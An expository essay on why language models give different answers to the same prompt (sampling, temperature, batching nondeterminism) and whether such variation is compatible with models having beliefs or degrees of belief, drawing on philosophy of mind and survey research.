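# Stable Belief and Committed Reasoning in Language Models Whose Outputs Can Be Resampled

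## How a language model comes to give different answers to one question

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write replies by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece of text each time. Chance usually plays a part in each addition, so a person who asks the same chatbot the same question twice may get different replies, which sometimes contradict each other. This has led philosophers and computer scientists to ask whether a system whose answers change on a second try can believe anything, and whether the reasoning it writes out is really reasoning or only text that happened to come out that way. Both questions depend on where the differences come from.

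### From scores to text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, follow a single step through. The network passes the text so far through its layers and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, z. A standard formula, softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

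p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

These probabilities are the *next-token distribution*. The T in the formula is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. The tutorial's toy case is a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token (rounded probabilities) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
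|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Randomness first enters when a separate piece of software, the sampler, picks one token. In effect, it divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, then generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. Many samplers first discard the unlikely tokens. One method, top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With that total at 80% and the temperature at 1, the first two options in the table add up to 84%, so the sampler drops the other two and rescales the remaining probabilities to 76% and 24%. At temperature zero, by convention, the sampler takes the top token without generating a random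 number.

The sampler then adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the sampler picks again. A different token at one step changes the input to every later step. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, picture the possibilities as a tree in which each finished text is a single path. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of twenty tokens, far too many to search. Still, every path has a definite probability, and in this sense a language model is a probability distribution over texts. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, write the probability of a path as the product of the next-token probabilities along it, including the probability of stopping where it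 stops.

Many recent models write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer. The model generates this text token by token, in the same loop as the answer, whether or not the user can see it. Hydari and Iqbal note that sampling over a longer text is enough to make two chains of thought take different routes, although some products also search over several candidate chains. Different routes are therefore not evidence of a hidden mechanism that explores routes at random.

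### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model, "Is 1,003 prime?" The example and its probabilities are invented. The answer is no, because 1,003 is 17 × 59. To show by trial division that a number this size is prime, the model would have to rule out every prime up to 31, the largest whose square is below 1,003. Its chain of thought always opens the same way, ruling out every prime up to 13. After "13 does not divide it", the next-token distribution gives "Next" a probability of 0.7 and "So" a probability of 0.3. If the sampler draws "Next", the model tries 17, finds that it is a factor and answers no. If the sampler draws "So", the model wrongly concludes that 1,003 is prime and answers yes.

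Each complete output is a *run*, and 70% of runs end in no. A *prefix* is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the next token depends on it. *Resampling* means generating again from the same prefix. Pressing a chatbot's "regenerate" button resamples from the question, but a researcher can also cut the chain of thought after "13 does not divide it" and resample from there. Continuations that share a prefix and then diverge are *branches*. The two that matter here are the branch that tries 17 and the branch that stops at 13.

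A few runs give a poor estimate of these rates. Three runs of the 1,003 question all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and a user who saw them agree would have no sign that the answer varies. With a hundred runs, the share of noes would usually be within five points of 70%. The share also depends on the temperature. If 0.7 and 0.3 are the probabilities at temperature 1, they become about 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2, so the 70% is hard to interpret as a degree of belief.

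An *instance* is a model's weights (the numbers set by training) together with one particular text in its context window, the stretch of text that the network can take in at once. The definition leaves out hardware because, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities explains, commercial services do not dedicate a machine to each conversation. Successive messages in one chat may go to different servers, each server handles many chats almost at once, and in the standard set-up the server that receives the next message processes the whole transcript again. On this definition, the two branches about 1,003 are different instances of one model because their texts differ.

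Rethink Priorities also points out that the network processes text supplied by a user in the same way as text it has generated. A researcher can type "Next, try 17" into the prefix and let the model continue, which makes it possible to use resampling to test which steps affect an answer.

### What stays the same from run to run

The weights, the prompt and the 0.7 probability of "Next" stay the same between two runs of the 1,003 question. More generally, *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with fixed weights as a fixed function from an input text to a distribution over outputs. Only the number the sampler draws differs between runs. A deterministic algorithm generates that number, so two copies of a model that start from the same random seed, under matched conditions, write the same text token for token. Hydari and Iqbal provide code that demonstrates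 this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI.

In ordinary use, other things can change between runs besides the random draw. A chatbot product may add the date, remembered facts about the user or fresh search results to the prompt, so the second run starts from a different prefix. The company may also have replaced the model without notice. Different answers are puzzling only when everything except the draw is the same.

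Setting the temperature to zero should remove the random draw and give one text per prompt, but in practice it often does not, because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰, minus 10²⁰, comes to 0 if the machine does the addition first and to 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation to batching. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so other traffic can alter the last digits of a token's score. This usually makes no difference to the text. But Joshi and colleagues imagine a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" scores 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny error reverses their ranking, and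 everything after that word may differ.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, and got 80 different texts. All thousand runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all thousand runs were identical, though they were slower.

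*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) identifies the same cause. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the small numerical differences change the probabilities themselves, so they can affect sampling at ordinary temperatures too. The next-token distribution is therefore fixed only up to rounding.

When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, choosing one over the other can sometimes change more than the wording of an answer. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes a simulated committee of language-model agents that discuss a decision over twenty rounds without random sampling. Sixteen exact replays reproduced every later message and the final state. In fifteen other replays, a slight change to the network's internal activations reversed a close choice between two tokens. The later text changed in all fifteen, and in three the committee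 reached a different final decision.

Rounding is a fault that engineers know how to remove, so it would be a weak basis for any conclusion about belief. Always returning the same text also doesn't give a machine a firmer opinion. Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic runs for a related reason. They argue that one fixed output per prompt hides the distribution behind it. A tester who ran the 1,003 question only at temperature zero would see "no" every time and never learn about the other 30% of answers.

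### Variation between branches and within them

A rate of 70 to 30 can arise in quite different ways, and a standard identity in probability theory separates them. Count an answer of no as 1 and an answer of yes as 0. The average over runs of the 1,003 question is then 0.7, and the variance, the usual measure of spread, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Now cut every run at some point and group the runs by their prefix. The identity is

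total variance = variance of the prefix averages + average of the variances within each prefix

Just after the fork, each of the 1,003 runs has a prefix ending in "Next" or "So". Every "Next" run answers no and every "So" run answers yes. If no counts as 1 and yes as 0, the averages for the two prefixes are 1 and 0. These averages have a variance of 0.21 across the runs, and answers don't vary within either prefix, so all of the variation is between branches.

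A second invented question is "Did the village's first mill stand before 1700?" Before answering, the model writes a paragraph about rivers, millstones and parish records. The paragraph is different each time, but none of it bears on the date, and the probabilities just before the answer are always 0.7 for no and 0.3 for yes. Every prefix has the same average, so the variance between prefixes is zero and the whole 0.21 lies within them. A user who only counted answers could not tell this case from the example of the number 1,003, where the answer follows from what the model has written.

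Most real questions presumably fall in the middle. If 60% of runs begin with prefixes that lead to "no" 90% of the time, and the other 40% begin with prefixes that lead to "no" 40% of the time, the overall rate of "no" is again 70%. The variance of 0.21 then divides into 0.06 between prefixes and 0.15 within them.

How the variation divides also depends on where the text is cut into prefix and continuation. Before the fork, all the runs on 1,003 share one prefix, so the whole 0.21 counts as variation within it. After the fork, all of it counts as variation between prefixes. In the mill example, this shift happens only when the sampler draws the answer itself. The probability of the answer token, taken alone, can therefore mislead. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, observe that the earlier text nearly determines the last few tokens of an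 output. The model will put almost all its probability on "no" in a run that has found the factor 17, and almost all of it on "yes" in a run that has stopped at 13, so neither probability shows the 70/30 split earlier in the text.

To see the structure, a researcher has to resample from partway through an answer, several times from each prefix. With only four continuations from each mill prefix, the averages would vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.05, and this could be mistaken for a real difference between prefixes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) addresses the same problem for questions rather than prefixes, separating the variance between test questions from the variance of repeated answers to one question.

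Bigelow and colleagues took single outputs from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and resampled the rest of the text from successive tokens. For one question, the most likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when the probability shifted almost entirely to a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) examines how much a model's answer can still change later in its reasoning. The study took 379 points at which a small reasoning model, working on mathematics problems, would have given the right answer if stopped, and ran four new continuations from each. At 348 of the points, all four kept the right answer. Twelve of the points came from reasoning chains that had originally ended in a wrong answer, and continuations from these kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared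 with 98.0% elsewhere. The sample excludes chains that had not yet reached a right answer, where the outcome is probably less settled, so the results are weak evidence of how such a model behaves early in a problem.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a method that cuts a chain of thought at a set fraction of its length, regenerates the rest and checks whether the original answer comes back. This happens more often when that answer was correct. The 1,003 example shows one simple way this can happen. If the cut falls before the fork, the original answer comes back 70% of the time for a run that answered no, but only 30% of the time for a run that answered yes. If the cut falls after the fork, the original answer always comes back, even if it was wrong.

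Variation in a model's answers may count against its having a belief. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names the object. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. The 30% of runs in which the model answers that 1,003 is prime raise the same suspicion, that it had no view on the matter until an answer was sampled.

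Does this variation count against reasoning? In the branch where the model tries dividing by 17, it gives a sound proof that 1,003 is not prime. It wrote that proof because a random number fell below 0.7. Had the number been higher, it would have written an equally fluent but bad argument that 1,003 is prime.

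## Whether varying answers rule out belief

The suspicion that a model has no view until the sampler draws an answer can be put as a short argument:

1. A system believes that P only if it has a stable disposition to treat P as true.
2. A language model with a sampler gives inconsistent answers to the question whether P, and no difference in context explains the inconsistency.
3. So the model does not believe that P.

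P stands for any statement, such as "1,003 is not prime". A disposition is a standing tendency, such as a glass's tendency to break when struck, which it has even if nobody ever strikes it. Line 1 is the *stability premise*, and line 2 is the *variation premise*. Stability here means stability across repeated runs of the same prompt.

The variation premise comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, but the conclusion about belief is a reconstruction. They themselves conclude that a chatbot's text has no meaning. They hold that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. For example, whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which one the speaker had in mind. They give several reasons for thinking that language models have no such intentions,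 including the randomness of sampling. They contrast a model with Sita, a woman giving directions to New York University. Sita could word her reply in many ways, but every wording would express the same beliefs about the F train. The tokens that a sampler chooses among share no such message. Each draw also constrains the later ones, so at any temperature above zero a model can give contradictory answers to the same question with no relevant change of context.

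The mere possibility that a model will contradict itself when resampled doesn't show that it lacks a belief. Almost every token has some probability above zero, so a sampler could in principle produce nearly any sentence, including "Paris is not the capital of France". People misspeak too, and nobody concludes that they lack the belief they meant to express. The argument against belief works only if the contradictions occur fairly often, and it has to be made separately for each statement. Even if it shows that a model doesn't believe "1,003 is not prime", the model may still believe that Paris is the capital of France.

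Because of its clause about context, the variation premise fits the example of the village mill better than it fits the example of 1,003. The two answers about 1,003 follow from different working, though nothing in the context explains why one run tried 17 and the other stopped at 13. In the mill example, the text before the answer has no bearing on the date, so nothing explains the contradiction at any stage.

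### What three accounts of belief require

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the stability premise is more plausible on some accounts than on others.

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, think and feel as a believer of it typically would. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. The believer's inner workings matter only because they support this pattern. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits, which suggests that the account can allow some inconsistency, since an extravert can stay at home one Saturday and still be an extravert.

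Schwitzgebel's full account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and he expects no early agreement on whether AI systems have any. He therefore defines a substitute, *belief\**, that leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that P if it meets five conditions:

- It would consistently output P, or something to the same effect, when asked directly.
- It would frequently output P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
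- It would rarely deny P, profess ignorance of it or deny its obvious consequences.
- It would commonly draw the conclusions that follow from P and its other beliefs*, where they matter to the text.
- It would keep these dispositions fairly stable unless it met new evidence against P.

Words like "consistently" and "rarely" don't specify a frequency, and Schwitzgebel considers this vagueness an advantage. A model that calls 1,003 prime in 30% of runs denies the truth too often to have the belief*, but one that does so in one run out of a thousand could still have it. In mixed cases, a system has some of the dispositions and lacks others. Schwitzgebel treats these as in-between cases of believing, a possibility that the argument's flat "does not believe" leaves out. Even perfectly uniform answers wouldn't be enough, since a model might answer "no" to "Is 1,003 prime?" every time and then use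 1,003 as an example of a prime in the next exercise it writes.

In early 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and the model answered correctly only some of the time. In one reply it first named iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel said the model lacked a belief* on this point, but thought that the models of the time probably did have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France. Those models are now old, but it still makes sense to judge topic by topic whether a model has a belief*.

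Representationalism takes a belief to be an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right part in guiding what the system does. On this account, varying answers are only indirect evidence about belief. A network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, are the same in every run up to the end of the prompt, apart from rounding. If the network represents 1,003 as composite while it processes the question, it does so even in the runs that end in "yes". Varying answers therefore can't show that this representation is present in some runs and absent from others, though they can suggest that it has little influence on what the model writes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, raise a similar worry when they ask whether representations that fail to guide behaviour consistently across prompts could be beliefs.

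*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards for deciding when an internal state counts as belief-like. Researchers usually look for such states with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, in this case whether the model represents a sentence as true. One standard, accuracy, requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as settled facts that its training text covers. The reason is that true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Another standard, coherence, requires the readings to respect logic and meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite ones.

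Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects. For example, a probe developed on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about the sizes of numbers. The standard of use requires that the model tends to rely on the state when it produces text. Researchers can test this by changing the activations from the pattern for "true" to the pattern for "false" and checking whether the model's answers get worse. A model can meet each of the four standards to a greater or lesser degree.

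Herrmann and Levinstein show why a state should meet several criteria for belief. An earlier team had built probes that reached high accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the test sentences contained no negations. On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probes had evidently detected a feature that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

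None of the four standards refers to repeated answers. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, partly because philosophers agree much less about how beliefs should relate across times than about how they should fit together at one time. Varying answers bear most directly on the use standard. Suppose a probe finds that a model represents "the mill stood before 1700" as false, but the model says it is true in 30% of runs. The representation may have some influence, since the model answers "no" more often, but it is a weak guide to what the model says. If the model answered "no" in 98% of runs, this problem would not arise, because use requires only a tendency.

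Interpretationism attributes beliefs and desires together, as the best explanation of what a system does. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Their example is coding agents, language models that write and test software over many steps. An agent that breaks a task into parts, runs tests and revises the code when a test fails is easy to describe as wanting to meet the user's specification and having beliefs about the state of the code. Two runs may reach working software by different routes and still fit this description, so interpretationism is compatible with a good deal of variation. Opposite answers are harder to explain. If a model calls 1,003 prime in three runs out of ten, no single belief about the number, combined with a desire to answer correctly,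 explains all ten answers. Smolin and Wilder have tested whether attributing one belief can nevertheless predict many different answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They are thinking mainly of cases where slightly rewording a question produces very different behaviour, and they suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a new agent, so that one wants to write poetry and another wants to win at chess. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour, in which case the inconsistent answers would be evidence of lying.

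Neither reply works well for repeated runs of one prompt. The user and the wording are the same each time, so a wish to please gives the model no reason to answer "no" on one run and "yes" on the next. Treating every run as a new agent removes the contradiction, but it makes stability across runs too easy to achieve, because an agent that exists for only one answer can't give a different one.

All three accounts thus allow a believer to give an occasional contrary answer. A dispositionalist can accept the stability premise if "stable" is a matter of degree, while a representationalist would accept it only as a claim about evidence. On all three accounts, it matters how often a model's answers conflict.

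### How often current models contradict themselves

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measures how reliably models answer 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or so. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The task stays the same within a family, but the right answer may change.

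The researchers ran each question six times on each of 18 models and calculated the chance that four runs picked at random from the six would all be right. For a model that gets five of the six right, the chance is one in three, because only five of the fifteen possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. The strictest measure multiplies these chances across the four questions in a family, so a model scores well only if it is likely to get all sixteen answers right, four per question.

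The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-answer measure, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further, and the lowest score among twelve models presented as representative was 18.6%.

The drop from about 97% to about 86% seems too small to reflect general unreliability. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on every question and its errors were independent, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models do much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. We would expect this pattern from a system with settled answers to most questions and unsettled answers to a few, but also from one that lacks the skill for a few of the tasks. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that the settled answers express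 beliefs.

The 85.8% probably also understates how stable these models are across repeated runs. The measure combines reruns with changes of wording and content, so some of the failures come from the variants. It also counts right answers rather than matching ones, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score zero despite being perfectly stable. Kelly and colleagues also selected for hard questions, keeping only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong at least once. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and miscounting mugs in a photograph is weak evidence about how stable a model's beliefs are on matters of fact. However, short questions with one right answer leave less room for disagreement between runs than questions of opinion do.

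*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports how consistently three models answered when each prompt was run ten times. The models simulated the answers of 340 survey respondents to two questions. The study scored agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. Simulating someone else's opinion consistently is different from holding an opinion, but the scores show that two models can be almost unvarying on a task where a third varies a good deal.

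The variation premise, then, is false as a general claim about language models, but it is true of particular models on particular questions, and there the argument has some force. Schwitzgebel reports that ChatGPT 4.5, asked whether waffles are better than eggs, sometimes favoured waffles, sometimes favoured eggs and sometimes declined to choose. It's hard to see what we would gain by saying that it nevertheless believed waffles were better.

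### Turning the randomness off

Anyone who controls the sampler can remove the variation. With a fixed seed, or at temperature zero with the rounding problem solved, the model gives the same answer to "Is 1,003 prime?" every time. If varying answers were all that prevented the model from having a belief, changing this setting would give it one, which is absurd because the weights and the scores they give each token haven't changed. Suppose a model answers "no" 70% of the time when asked whether the mill was built by 1700. If it is set to always choose its top-ranked token, it will answer "no" every time, but it will have no more of a view about the mill than it did before.

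The same applies to raising the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "Paris" a probability of 99.9% and a single rival token the remaining 0.1%. The probability of "Paris" falls to 97% at temperature 2 and 80% at temperature 5. The answers become less consistent, but it would be odd to say that the model's belief about France has weakened. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves note that an engineer sets the temperature to suit the application. The engineer therefore partly determines how inconsistent the model's answers are.

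This reply shows that sampled answers, at whatever setting is in use, are the wrong place to look for stability, but it doesn't show that models with varying answers have beliefs. A defender of the argument can revise the stability premise to say that a stable disposition is one that would survive small changes in circumstances, and that a different random number is about as small a change as there could be. On this reading, a fixed seed only hides the instability. Similarly, a machine that tosses a coin in exactly the same way every time can always get heads without the coin being biased toward heads. The revised argument is about the probabilities behind the answers, so its defender has to say how strongly those probabilities must favor one answer to count as a belief.

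*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses what it calls the robustness strategy, which is similar to the argument from variation but more cautious. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should become less confident that the student understands arithmetic, because cheating or memorised answers would now explain the good marks better. In the same way, a model's failures on some tasks should lower confidence that it has the ability its successes suggested.

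Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures often have causes other than a lack of ability. They rely on the distinction between *competence*, the underlying ability, and *performance*, what a system does on a given occasion. For instance, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

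A sampler could interfere with performance in a comparable way. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 98%, an occasional wrong answer looks like a slip of the tongue. That explanation is less plausible at 70%, and it fails in the mill case, where the model's probabilities are split just before the answer and the sampler has no clear answer to distort. Millière and Buckner (2026) add in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that performance can also overstate competence. A model may get a test right because the questions were in its training data or because some superficial cue gave the answers away. A run of identical correct answers is therefore not conclusive evidence of competence either.

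### People also change their answers

If inconsistent answers ruled out belief, people would have fewer beliefs than they suppose. Philip Converse's 1964 paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. When people were asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, their answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the match should have worsened with time. Converse concluded that a small group had a fixed opinion and that the rest were answering more or less at random. He later called such answers "non-attitudes".

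In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a different explanation: most people hold many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind when the interviewer asks. Their evidence came from a 1987 survey of about 450 Americans, about 360 of whom gave a second interview roughly a month later. The interviewers asked people what came to mind as they thought about questions such as whether the government should guarantee everyone a job. People who mentioned considerations on both sides tended to give less stable answers. On this theory, someone whose answer changes has conflicting thoughts about the issue rather than none.

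Factual guesses vary too. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked some people to guess again immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was, on the whole, more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of averaging in another person's guess, and a second guess three weeks later gave roughly a third. Averaging wouldn't have helped if each person had reported the same stored number twice. Vul and Pashler concluded that people's guesses behave like samples from a range of possibilities in their minds.

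*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares people with nine language models playing human respondents. People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again, but the models often answer more consistently than people do. Chidichimo and colleagues count this as a fault because they want to simulate people accurately. The comparison shows how consistently a model plays a role.

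These studies refute a strict version of the stability premise, on which one contradictory answer rules out belief. But they support belief in language models less than the reply "people vary too" suggests. Converse reasoned from unstable answers in much the same way as the argument from variation, and concluded that many people had no opinion to report. The examples also come from topics on which it is natural to hesitate to call an answer a belief. Few people have ever looked up the share of the world's airports in the United States, and someone who guesses 20% one day and 30% three weeks later may not believe either figure, though they will name the same home town in each interview.

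Converse's thirteen in twenty and a model's 70% also measure different things, despite looking similar. Between two interviews, a person reads the news, talks to friends and perhaps remembers the earlier answer. Vul and Pashler's participants who guessed again immediately presumably still remembered their first guess, which may be why the second added so little. Nobody can return a person to the same state and ask again, but this is routine with a language model, whose second run contains no trace of the first.

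### Contradictory beliefs or none

People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and we usually call them irrational rather than deny that they believe anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate a norm of coherence that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. If a language model is more like the person than the toaster, its contradictory answers may be a failure to believe as it should, and they don't show that it has no beliefs.

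Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on how it was trained. They start from the idea that a belief succeeds if it is true and fails if it is false. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not a mistake if you aren't, but believing it is. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states of this kind, because its internal states succeed if they help it predict the next token, whether or not they represent the world correctly. Since the training text is full of contradictions, there is also no reason to require the model to be coherent. But when human raters reward a model for truthful answers, representing the world truthfully can become part of the purpose of its internal states, and the norm of coherence then applies to them. Commercial chatbots have usually had this kind of training. Hofweber and colleagues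 acknowledge that the link to truth may be looser than this suggests, because raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

Even so, this reply can't establish that a model has beliefs. A coin that lands heads and then tails hasn't contradicted itself. To say that a model's inconsistent answers violate a norm, we need independent reason to think that it has beliefs, such as evidence that it draws appropriate conclusions from P or that an internal representation of P guides what it writes. There is also a limit to how incoherent a believer can be. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a subject's states make sense as beliefs only if they form a largely coherent system. An isolated contradiction among sensible answers is easier to call irrational than a system in which everything conflicts. The norm also applies to beliefs that one subject holds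 at one time, and it isn't obvious that two separate runs belong to one subject.

It is also hard to tell when a model has broken the norm. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a chatbot is trained to two conflicting standards. Its early training rewards it for modelling contradictory text, and its later training rewards truthfulness. An inconsistent pair of answers could therefore be a failure by the second standard or a success by the first. They propose training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. In a related experiment, the model's probabilities rose and fell with the degree of incoherence in the training text. They largely take this as a sign that norms of rationality affect the model, but a system that only reproduced the statistics of its text would show the same pattern. A 70/30 split on the date of the village mill might then reflect only that seven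 in ten of the local histories in the training text give the later date.

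## Whether the spread of answers is a degree of belief

Someone who finds that local histories disagree about whether the village mill stood before 1700 will probably think it doubtful, rather than flatly believe or disbelieve it. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and measure it from 0 (certain the statement is false) to 1 (certain it is true). This suggests a more charitable reading of a model whose answers vary. If a model asked the same question about the mill says "no" in 70% of runs, perhaps it has a credence of 0.7 that the mill came later, and the other 30% of runs express its doubt.

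Researchers often attribute confidence to models in this way, and in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that these researchers mostly mean it literally. On this reading, the researchers are claiming that a model has the same kind of state as a person who is fairly sure of something, and that this state helps to explain what the model does. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a sentence is true, but a state that carries this information need not come in degrees. Even if models do have degrees of belief, the three usual ways of measuring them may give the wrong figures.

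### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask it a question such as "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Suppose the model replies "75%". The sampler draws that number like any other text, so the next run may produce "60%". Models also learn from text in which people state how sure they are, so a model may produce such a figure because people write that way, whatever its own internal state.

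Researchers can ask a model a hundred times who directed a particular film and count the answers. If 95 runs name David Fincher, they infer that the model's credence in Fincher is about 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, they infer that it is about 0.4. Keeling and Street object that the counts depend on the sampler's settings as well as on the model. They add that, even with the settings fixed, nobody has explained why a credence of 0.7 in an answer should lead the model to give that answer 70% of the time.

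A third method skips the sampling and reads the probability of "Yes" directly from the next-token distribution. But this is the probability of a token, whereas a credence concerns a statement. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so the researcher has to add up all the affirmative tokens. The yes and no totals still don't reach 100%, because irrelevant words such as "triangle" get a little probability too. Dividing the yes total by the sum of the two removes these words, but it also removes "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express attitudes to the question. Suppose a model gives 56% to yes words, 24% to no words and 20% to "probably". The division yields a credence of 0.7, but counting "probably" as a yes would make it 0.76, and neither choice is obviously right.

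Rewording the question can also change the probabilities. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, although both concern the same statement. A researcher could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street reply that this would require a separate argument for why the average should reveal a credence.

### What temperature does to the number

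Take a one-token answer to the mill question, with 70% on "no" and 30% on "yes" at temperature 1. The odds are 7 to 3, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two raw scores. The softmax formula divides that gap by the temperature, so at temperature T

odds of "no" to "yes" = (7/3)^(1/T)

Temperature 0.5 squares the odds to 49 to 9, giving the 84% share mentioned earlier, and temperature 2 takes their square root, about 1.53 to 1, giving the 60%. A user can produce any share between 50% and 100% from the same weights by changing the temperature, and setting top-p to 60% would remove "yes" altogether. The model's own credence should not depend on a setting the user chooses.

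In this example "no" stays ahead at every temperature, but when several tokens share a meaning, temperature can change which answer is more common. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 40%, "No" 35% and "Nope" 25%. At temperature 1, 60% of runs give a negative answer. At temperature 0.25 only 42% do, and at temperature zero every run gives "Yes".

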